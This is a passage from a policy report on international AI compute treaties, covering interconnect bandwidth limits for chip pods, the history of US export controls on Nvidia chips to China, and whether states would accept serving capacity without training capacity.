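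Shared disks also give a violator a way around the limit. Wu and colleagues describe data centres in which the storage network is separate from the network between chips and carries up to 50 GB per second for each eight-chip server. Nine such servers have 72 chips and could together move 450 GB per second through storage, more than three times the training estimate. If inspectors slowed only the network between chips, an operator could train by writing gradients to shared disks and reading them back. The limit therefore has to cover every connection that leaves a pod.

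### A limit for each size of pod

Text alone exceeds the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. A 72-chip pod would need an estimated 1.4 MB per second, or 3.8 MB per second at the prompt-reading speed LMSYS measured. A treaty could instead set the limit per chip, for example at 50 KB per second, so that larger pods would have larger allowances.

But larger allowances would also help a violator, because the updates that training pods exchange do not grow with the pod. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, raising the limit from 1 MB per second to 3.8 MB per second to accommodate the fastest racks would cut the safety margin from 270-fold to about 70-fold. The margin would disappear if the violator also used Covenant-style compression and had only one update to receive, though that combination is untested.

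### What it would cost to stay within the limits

The simplest way to comply is to keep both phases in one pod. A 72-chip rack can read prompts on some chips and write answers on others, moving the KV cache over the rack's internal links. The operator loses some flexibility because it can move chips between the two jobs only in whole groups. In the Moonshot calculation for 96 H20s, the best arrangement used nine groups of eight chips for prompts and three groups for answers, which left about a tenth of the answer-writing capacity idle.

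An operator could also use the chips that write answers to read follow-up messages. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) explains that in standard disaggregated serving, the KV cache moves only from the prompt chips to the answer chips. The prompt chips never receive the cache for the answer, so each new message has to go through the whole process again. If the answer chips read the new text, only the cache for the first prompt has to move.

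Serving from very small pods is more expensive because each chip produces fewer tokens. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that two new Nvidia chips running DeepSeek-R1 produced 3,072 tokens per second each when they handled both prompt processing and generation, with 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. For the same mix, LMSYS's figures for a rack of 72 older chips work out to about 6,600 per chip. The tests used different software, so the twofold difference is only a rough estimate of the throughput lost by using small pods.

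That drawback may matter less for some customers. Stratechery argues that agents can tolerate slower, cheaper hardware when no person is waiting for them, and expects such work to become by far the largest market for inference. Nvidia and Cerebras are instead betting that agents will need answers even faster than people do.

A treaty could also allow fast traffic between pods in one direction only. Prompt pods could send KV caches to answer pods quickly, but the answer pods could send nothing back except text. Ordinary training would still be slow, because every pod needs to receive the averaged gradients as well as send its own. Inspectors would have to check that the fast links never formed a loop, because pods can average gradients by passing them around a ring in which each pod sends only to the next.

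This one-way rule would forbid some current practices. DeepSeek's answer-writing chips save their KV caches to shared disks, and the prompt-reading chips later read them, so data flows in both directions. Wu and colleagues' system sends caches directly from the answer chips to the prompt chips. Under the rule, the prompt chips would have to process earlier answers again whenever a conversation continued. In one day, DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion tokens and processed 266 billion input tokens that were not in a saved cache. If every answer came back in a later prompt, the prompt chips would have about 63 percent more tokens to process. The real increase would be smaller, since many conversations end after one answer.

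A treaty could instead allow larger pods and monitor them more closely. DeepSeek's two groups, with 176 chips in all, would fit in a single pod, where an operator could train at full speed. At half their rated speed, 176 H800s would take a little over four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The prompt-reading cluster of 512 H200s that the Moonshot researchers consider would take about six weeks. To match the largest runs of 2025, the H800s would need about 180 years and the H200s about 62. Larger pods are therefore a small concession in a treaty that bans only runs of 10^27 FLOP, but under the MIRI draft inspectors would also need to verify what the chips inside each pod were doing, for example by rerunning some of the work.

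Chips with permanent weights, like Taalas's HC1, would need no limit on their links, since no amount of bandwidth would let them pretrain a new model. But they are poorly suited to long conversations. One conversation of 128,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3 needs 9 GB of KV cache, and the HC1 has only its on-chip SRAM to hold it. An operator could store the cache elsewhere, but that would be slower. If the operator used ordinary GPUs to read the prompts, inspectors would still have to monitor those GPUs.

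### What sixteen unmonitored chips can serve

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 GB of memory, which must hold the model's weights and the KV caches of all current conversations. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that the KV cache for a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B takes 42 GB, and the cache for a million-token conversation takes 328 GB. The table applies the same calculation to several models but leaves out the chips' working memory, so its last column is an upper bound.

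| Model and number format | Weights | Memory left | KV cache per token | 128,000-token conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 16 bits | 140 GB | 1,140 GB | 328 KB | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | 875 GB | 516 KB | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | 671 GB | 609 GB | 70 KB | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 16 bits | 1,342 GB | does not fit | 70 KB | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 8 bits | 284 GB | 996 GB | no figure | no figure |
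| DeepSeek V4 Pro, experts in 4 bits | at least 800 GB | at most 480 GB | no figure | no figure |

V4 Pro does not fit in the memory of 16 H100s at one byte per parameter. But LMSYS (2026) notes that DeepSeek released it with the experts' weights in 4 bits, and the experts contain most of the parameters. The H20 server that ran it had eight chips with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB, which is less than the memory of 16 H100s.

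A cluster this small could support only a modest business. LMSYS measured 5,700 output tokens per second from each eight-chip H20 server running DeepSeek-R1. Two such servers could generate answers for about 540 people at once at the 20 to 22 tokens per second that DeepSeek's users received, and the operator would need more chips to process the prompts. H100s would do somewhat better. A private model of 6 trillion parameters, Lucid Computing's estimate for the current frontier, would need at least 3 TB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. That would take at least 38 H100s, so anyone serving such a model would have to register the cluster.

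## What chip export controls have shown

The export rules that the United States has applied to China since October 2022 are the nearest real test of letting other countries buy only limited AI hardware. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets technical limits for AI chips. Until 2026, its default was to deny a licence for any chip above them. BIS has changed the limits several times, and Nvidia has twice designed chips to fit them.

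| Date | What the United States restricted | What Chinese companies could still buy from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | chips with both fast computing and fast links | A800 and H800, with full computing speed and slower links |
| October 2023 | chips above limits on computing speed, or on computing speed for their size | H20, with slow computing and fast memory |
| April 2025 | the H20 as well | nothing comparable without a licence |
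| January 2026 | chips above much higher limits, with conditions on sales below them | H200, if BIS approves a licence |

These export controls differ from a treaty. The United States sets them alone, to stay ahead of China, so Chinese companies have a strong incentive to get as much computing capacity as they can. BIS applies the controls when a company sells a chip. It does not keep a register of where chips go afterwards, limit how many a buyer links together, or station inspectors in Chinese data centres. Evasion of the controls is therefore only weak evidence that buyers would evade a treaty with inspections. The controls are better evidence of how chip designers and engineers respond to numerical limits.

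### The limit on link speed

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. According to the law firm Covington (2022), the first was whether it could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, totalled across all its connections except those to memory. The second was whether it could perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Fortune (2023) reports that American officials included link speed because chips with fast links are especially suited to large data centres and supercomputers.

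Nvidia's A100 had a link speed of 600 GB per second. The company cut this to 400, renamed the chip the A800, and sold it in China. It then made the H800 from the H100 by cutting the link speed by more than half. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to The Express Tribune. Buyers didn't need to defeat the limit, because a chip within it could still train large models.

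BIS came to the same conclusion a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" training capability. The new rule dropped link speed altogether, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced, and relied on two other measures:

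- **Total processing performance** is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. The H100 scores about 15,800.
- **Performance density** is that score relative to the chip's area. A data-centre chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was high enough. This stopped buyers from matching a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones.

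The rule also created a middle tier of slightly weaker chips, which sellers could export to China only after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection.

Treaty drafters could borrow the export controls' scoring method, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them. Multiplying by bits also gives an H100 about the same score in 8 bits as in 16, which would remove the twofold ambiguity in treaty limits stated in plain FLOP/s.

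### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on the 2,048 H800s described at the start. According to its technical report, the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days if every chip worked throughout. The run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a third of its rated 16-bit speed. Estimates of training time often assume chips average half their rated speed. The H800's slower links may explain some of the difference, but the average alone isn't enough to determine how much.

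DeepSeek's engineers changed both the model and the software to suit the hardware, as their technical report and Zhao and colleagues describe:

- Each server held a group of experts, and the model chose each token's experts from no more than four groups. A token therefore never had to visit more than four servers at a layer.
- The engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.
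- They scheduled the work so that chips could keep calculating while data travelled between them.
- They sent some intermediate results as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.
- They gave each server eight fast network cards, one for every chip, to make up for the slower links inside it.

This is good evidence that developers can adapt when a rule cuts link speed by a factor of 2.25. It is much weaker evidence about the interconnect limits in treaty proposals, which are far lower. The export rule also slowed the links inside a server and left the network between servers at full speed, while an interconnect limit would do the reverse. The network card serving a single H800 could carry 50,000 times the 1 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for a whole pod.

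DeepSeek's methods would not close a gap of that size. Its layout spread one copy of the model over 1,024 chips, which would have filled at least 15 pods of 72 chips, and the pods would have had to exchange intermediate results constantly. Sending each token through fewer servers and doing other work during delays reduce the slowdown from this traffic by modest factors. Fitting a run under a treaty limit would instead depend on low-communication training.

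V3 was also less than one percent of the size of the largest training runs of 2025. It does not show whether H800s could have supported a run 150 times larger, in which more chips would have had to exchange data.

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had restricted the H800. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, a guest post for ChinaTalk, that Chinese companies had stockpiled H800s before the rule changed, and estimates that export controls take one or two years to have their full effect. He therefore sees V3 as evidence that the first limits were too loose, not that controls fail in principle. His explanation fits the dates, but he can't show what DeepSeek would have achieved without the stockpile.

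A treaty body could correct a loose limit more easily than BIS can, because export rules cannot recall chips already shipped, while a treaty body could require owners to bring those chips into monitored facilities.

### Whether the H20 was harmless

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 export limits. These required a data-centre chip of ordinary density to have a processing score below 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's. The rule did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100.

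| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance score | about 15,800 | under 2,400 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |

Somala reports that the H20 generates up to 20 percent more tokens per second than the H100 and takes 25 percent less time per token when it serves few requests at once. He says chips use only about 10 percent of their computing capacity when they generate text, because memory is the bottleneck. At that rate an H100 uses about 1,600 points of its processing performance score, which an H20 could supply. The H20's speed advantage is then close to its 18 percent advantage in memory bandwidth.

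The advantage is limited to some kinds of inference. DeepSeek's method of compressing the KV cache shrinks it by more than 90 percent, so computing speed matters more in short and medium conversations, and the H100 regains its lead. Processing prompts also depends mainly on computing speed, which is why the Moonshot researchers gave long prompts to H200s.

People who debated the H20 disagreed about whether China should have more inference capacity. Somala wanted to ban the chip because he thinks inference increasingly drives progress in AI. Models that reason at length can generate training data for their successors, and automated researchers need inference to propose experiments. He adds that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are scattered groups, which are poor for training but adequate for inference.

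He also calculates that if China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. This calculation is weak because it holds American efficiency fixed, even though DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can use them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, agreed that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems, but wrote that restricting the H20 "goes too far" and would give Chinese competitors an opening. Nvidia reported that the April 2025 restriction cost it $5.5 billion. ITIF calls the H20 comparable to the H100, which is roughly true of its memory but not of its computing speed.

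The H20's low computing power made training several times more expensive but did not prevent it, so the chip was never inference-only in the sense that treaty drafters intend. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and a million H20s have about as much computing capacity as 150,000 H100s. If H20s could run as close to their rated speed as DeepSeek's H800s did, about 14,000 of them could have repeated DeepSeek's V3 training run in the same two months.

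The MIRI draft's original test of computing capacity would have missed the H20, as it would have missed the A100. Under that test, an owner could have linked more than 100 H20s without registering them. The added memory test covers clusters of as few as 14.

### Fewer restrictions on the chip, more on the sale

In December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case if a chip scores under 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The seller must also meet several conditions:

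- It may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and protect the site.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.

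IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the two technical limits as proxies for a chip's usefulness in training. The rule does not cap link speed or the size of a buyer's cluster, though sellers have to declare a chip's link speed and the laboratory checks the figure.

The rule also reverses the approach that produced the H800 and H20, because Chinese companies would get the same chips as American companies, but fewer of them. BIS requires the product to be on sale in the United States already and ties the quota to American sales. Taken literally, this leaves almost no quota for a weakened chip that Nvidia makes only for China.

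*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the rule strategically incoherent. McGuire argues that faithful enforcement would probably block most or all of the exports, while loose enforcement would address none of the dangers that led to the controls.

McGuire's main objection to the quota is its size. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so China could buy about 1 million. He calculates that this would increase the computing capacity China installs in 2026 by 250 percent compared with using only Chinese chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) similarly estimates that China could buy almost 900,000, more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year.

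A million H200s have about the same computing capacity as a million H100s. If a developer could link them all and run them at half speed, the chips would match the largest training runs of 2025 in 12 days. A quota on sales can preserve America's lead, but one this large does not prevent anyone from training a frontier model.

McGuire also doubts that BIS could prove a certification false. For example, Tencent is a likely buyer that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company, yet the seller would have to certify that Tencent keeps the military from using the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly finds the conditions hard to audit and enforce after the sale. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but its strongest check, the laboratory test, takes place before export and cannot show how buyers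 use the chips.

The government's case for the rule is partly commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. McGuire considers the gain modest and would ban all AI chip exports to China.

### Software that keeps chips apart

In March 2026 Reuters saw a draft American rule that came closer to the treaty proposals. The draft would regulate exports to most of the world, including allies, according to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the Reuters story in The Indian Express. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that prevents anyone from linking them to other chips in a cluster.

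Larger purchases would come with stricter conditions. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from American officials. For 200,000 or more, the United States might ask the buyer's country for security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

The software condition resembles the fixed set that RAND's researchers proposed, but the lock would be software on machines the buyer controls, so exporters would have to detect tampering remotely. A buyer who defeated the lock on 1,000 H100s could break the MIRI draft's training ban in about three weeks, as could a hidden facility of the same size.

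The reported wording also does not specify how many chips make a cluster. Large models run across several chips, so a ban on all links between chips would stop buyers from serving them. A workable rule would have to permit pods of linked chips but block connections between pods. It would also have to address buyers who train a model over the internet using several exempt sites.

Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the rule could help prevent smuggling to China, but that its licence requirements were too broad and might serve as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department confirmed it was debating new rules and said it wanted to build on its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule was still a draft, and its software condition remains untested.

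In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited most countries to AI chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s each until 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies. The law firm Steptoe notes that countries left out of the most favoured group, such as Poland and Israel, objected, and that critics expected the rule to push buyers towards China. The Trump administration revoked it in May 2025, before it took effect.

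### What buyers did

Chinese companies bought the H800 and H20 in large numbers while they could. ByteDance and Tencent increased their H20 orders after DeepSeek released its models, according to Somala. By October 2023 BIS had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies using chips they could not legally import, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Institute for Security and Technology now describes remote access through cloud services as a path of least resistance around the controls.

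Smuggling is harder to measure. Steptoe cites a 2023 simulation by the Center for a New American Security that estimated it at up to 12,500 chips a year, and adds that the true number may be far higher. The estimate is small compared with a million H20s, but 12,500 H100s would be enough to break the MIRI draft's training ban in about two days.

American lawmakers have responded with proposals to monitor chips after they are sold. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). This would give export controls a small part of the register proposed in the MIRI draft, covering where chips are but not how they are used.

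Chinese manufacturers have also increased production. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its 910C chips and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. DeepSeek found that the 910C could reach 60 percent of the H100's speed for inference. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might help Chinese suppliers replace the restricted chips with their own. Unlike American export rules, a treaty that tracked production in every member state would cover these chips.

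The response to the H200 has been less clear. McGuire cites reports that Chinese companies ordered 2 million, twice what the quota would allow. But Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (January 2026) that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had claimed China was "rejecting" the chip. Both could be true if the companies wanted the chips but their government preferred that they not buy them. In March, Reuters reported that American security requirements were holding up the shipments and might lead China not to buy any.

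## Whether states would accept serving capacity without training capacity

The United States wrote its export rules without consulting China, but a treaty would need the signatures of China and other governments, and each would compare what it gave up with what its rivals kept. Whether they would accept depends on which of two bargains the treaty contains. In a symmetric bargain, all members, including the United States and China, stop training frontier models and go on serving existing ones. In a tiered bargain, some states keep training while others may only serve. People often confuse the two because the same hardware suits both. A rack that cannot exchange gradients with other racks could help enforce a training ban on all members, or it could be the only product one country agrees to sell another.

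### Which bargain each proposal contains

The MIRI draft's ban on training at 10^24 FLOP applies equally to everyone, including American and Chinese companies. But the United States and China control approvals and lasting changes to the limits, so other members would have less say over the limits they share.

| Proposal | Who could train frontier models | Kind of bargain |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | nobody | symmetric, with extra powers for the United States and China |
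| Hardwired pause | nobody, for about ten years | symmetric |
| *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal | licensed developers, below 10^27 FLOP | one ceiling for all, but possibly tiered below it |
| RAND's fixed set, as an export product | mainly the exporting country | tiered |
| American draft export rule of March 2026 | mainly the United States | tiered |
| Amodei and the Institute for Progress | American companies, at a managed pace | tiered, through export controls |

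*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal might or might not put some countries in a lower position than others, depending on which countries' companies received licences. A seller could adopt the policies in the last three rows on its own, so the buyers would not have agreed to their lower position.

Supporters of a treaty sometimes point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft, describes its bargain as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while the rest of the world gives them up and gets nuclear power as compensation. His draft borrows only part of that bargain. It would ban large training runs for everyone, but members could still use the technology for permitted purposes, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect them.

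Scher cites such precedents only to show that governments have done similar things before, and he lists ways in which AI differs. Companies develop AI, while governments own nuclear weapons. More capable AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and most people do not yet see it as a danger. Much more money is at stake. Scher compares the $10 billion market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments banned in the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value. The comparison is loose because it measures a market against the value of one company's shares, and Scher himself puts the gap between the industries at about thirtyfold.

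### The lasting disadvantage

A symmetric freeze would preserve whatever lead existed when it began. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China could catch up in roughly that time if only the United States stopped, but if both stopped for ten years, China might go that long without a model as good as the best American one.

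A tiered bargain, in which one side keeps training models and the other may only serve them, would widen the gap between them. At the recent growth rates Rahman uses, the effective size of training runs increases about 14-fold a year, so a seven-month lead is a little under a fivefold difference. A symmetric freeze would hold the difference there, but under a tiered bargain it would reach about 900-fold after two years if the training state kept its recent pace. The serving state could use better models only if the training state chose to sell them.

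Dependence on other countries' models is a problem under both bargains. Under the hardwired pause, chips might run only approved models, and the most capable of these would belong to American companies. A foreign operator would need permission from the owner as well as the treaty body, and the owner's government might intervene. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* reports, without citing the order itself, that the US Commerce Department imposed a worldwide pause on Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026. If that is accurate, a government has already withdrawn models from customers in other countries.

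Open-weight models reduce this dependence, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But these models trail the frontier, and a freeze would preserve that gap too.

States would also lose some of their research base. The MIRI draft would allow small experiments but restrict research on better training methods. Specialists would move to other fields, and a country that wanted to resume after ten years would have to train new specialists. The United States and China would lose specialists too, but their companies would keep the code, data and experience from earlier frontier runs. In a tiered bargain, researchers in the serving countries could move to a country that still trained models.

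Finally, a freeze would protect the companies that were ahead when it began. For most countries these "privileged monopolists", as Eichengreen and colleagues call them, would be foreign, so national regulators would have limited power over their prices.

### Replies to the objection

Supporters reply that serving models is very valuable even without training them, as Eichengreen and colleagues argue in Mint. The MIRI draft adds an incentive by letting only members own AI chips. These arguments are most persuasive for countries that have never trained a frontier model, because they would give up little and gain a more secure supply of chips. They leave open what members would pay for the models. A treaty could require model owners to license their models to every member on equal terms, but the owners would probably resist.

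A second reply is to share research sites. The hardwired pause's "scientific preserves" would give researchers from serving countries somewhere to work with training-capable chips. The MIRI draft goes further and makes a jointly monitored AI development project one of the conditions for ending the agreement. Finke says such a project would remove the race between companies and let governments decide how much effort goes into safety, but would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member. If the restrictions could not end until a particular state joined the project, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

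Supporters can also offer an end date, so that the disadvantage is temporary. The hardwired pause would last about ten years, though Eichengreen and colleagues say it could last longer. Finke recommends five years.

The last reply is that the lead may be worth much less than governments think. Scher says that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it.

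Whether a government would accept serving capacity without training capacity depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how likely it thinks it is to win the race. Suppose a state values a decisive lead at W and expects to win it with probability p, and a race ends with probability q in a catastrophe that means a loss of L for the state. The state would rather race than pause if p × W is greater than q × L. If L is ten times W, a leader who expects to win with 60 percent probability will race unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above 6 percent. A laggard who puts its chance of winning at 10 percent will prefer a pause once the risk passes 1 percent. (The formula omits the harm to the laggard if its rival wins, which is a further reason for it to pause.) So two governments that agree about the danger could still disagree about a treaty because their chances of winning differ.

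### What inspection would cost the leader

"Proving the Negative", an August 2026 article in the American defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks, gives another reason why a leader might refuse. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt, and how much spying, a government would tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

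The article applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size, and a jointly run office would compare chip records with the declarations. The office might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what work they do. From this it could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading company organises its research. Fixed missile silos are much easier to inspect, because they have one purpose and are visible from outside. The article places AI data centres between silos and biotechnology plants, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon.

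The article's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better analysis of the records would catch more violations, but it would also reveal more secrets, and a rival could store the records and reanalyse them later with better AI. Limiting what inspectors see would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty could use to demand further checks. The article therefore proposes letting the inspected country confirm exactly what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. It admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

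Hardware that cannot train would ease part of this problem. If every chip in a building were inference-only, inspectors could check the chips without examining customers' work. An interconnect limit would give a similar but weaker assurance. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden sites in the places governments most want to keep closed, including military ones.

Even if monitoring protected privacy perfectly, a leading state might still refuse it. The article argues that a state will want mutual warning if it doubts that a small lead will last. A state that expects a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring, which would give its rival time to react. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", the article says. It therefore argues for a warning system that would let both sides continue development, which it considers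 a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. A ban on frontier training would require more of the leading state, so the argument applies to it more strongly.

### Leaving the agreement

States are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, but the right to leave makes everyone else less secure. Finke studied how such an agreement should end. He assumed a limit on training computation like the MIRI draft's, with the NATO countries and China as members and no technical means for one member to shut down another's chips. Under those conditions, members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

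None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed defines a goal that, once met, would end the whole treaty. They mostly specify their duration and how a dissatisfied state may leave.

| Agreement | Planned length | Notice before leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | at least about 14 years | 2 years | several members broke it or its spirit, then Japan gave notice |
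| START (nuclear arms, 1991) | 15 years | 6 months | a new agreement followed the Soviet collapse |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |
| Paris Agreement | no end date | 1 year, after the first 3 | the United States gave notice twice |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | |

Some treaties let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it said prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used one to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognise the withdrawal.

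Under Finke's proposal, members would create a new organisation at the start and give it five years to define when AI development would be safe enough to resume. They could then accept its conditions, extend the agreement for two years, or end it. A fixed end date alone would be simple to verify, but companies that expected the treaty to lapse would spend the last years preparing to race. Finke prefers conditions that depend on the danger, and thinks a leader with a larger advantage could accept more of them, even if they were harder to verify.

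Finke would include an extraordinary-events clause mainly because a non-member might catch up, and would leave it out if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He set the notice period at four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took that long to build. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

The permitted hardware determines how useful four months' notice is. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left with 100,000 H100s could reconnect them at full speed and match the largest training runs of 2025 in under four months. Under a mature hardwired pause, the same state would first have to manufacture training-capable chips, so the others would have longer to respond. But joining would also be riskier for a state that could not resume training quickly, particularly if it doubted that the others had retired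 their chips. Finke ranks freedom of action just below an accurate measure of danger among the things members would want, and retiring chips gives up some of that freedom to gain security.

### Export controls as leverage

Supporters of American export controls often argue that the controls would help bring about a pause, because China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose a race. If the United States first gave China equal access to chips, China could race on equal terms and would have less reason to negotiate. Supporters also argue that countries disarm as part of a treaty rather than before one, and that dropping the controls would not undo the diplomatic damage they have caused since 2022.

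Opponents reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but that trust is scarce. They argue that AI chips have such wide civilian uses that a ban on selling them looks more like an oil embargo, which governments treat as a hostile act, than a refusal to sell fighter jets. They think easing the controls would restore some of the lost trust. They also note that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed controls in order to negotiate a pause.

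Events in 2026 support both sides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That supports the argument for leverage, at least for getting talks started. But export controls also made a safety proposal look like a trade weapon in China. When Amodei combined his call for a slower pace with a call for tighter controls, the state-backed Global Times answered that his real aim was to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports.

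States could also distrust the hardware itself. Free Times says that China is sceptical of Western verification technology, and cites China's rebuke of Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A treaty that relied on locks inside American-designed chips would have to overcome the same suspicion.

Leverage also doesn't make the country that holds it want a pause. A larger American lead might make China more willing to stop, but it would make American leaders more confident of winning. The United States could use the controls as leverage by offering to lift them. The MIRI draft would in effect do this, because members would normally approve chip sales to one another.

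### What governments said by December 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a ban on frontier training. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit in Washington, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's name for AI.) He had earlier called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that after meeting President Xi, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. His two descriptions of China's position are hard to reconcile, but he rejected a slowdown both times.

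China's foreign ministry has not publicly called for a pause. Asked about the American executives' calls for a slowdown, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, and Mint also reports that China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework to cover the risk of AI escaping that control. China therefore acknowledges the danger that worries treaty drafters but has not accepted their remedy.

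The United States and China agreed at their September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House account quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

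Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

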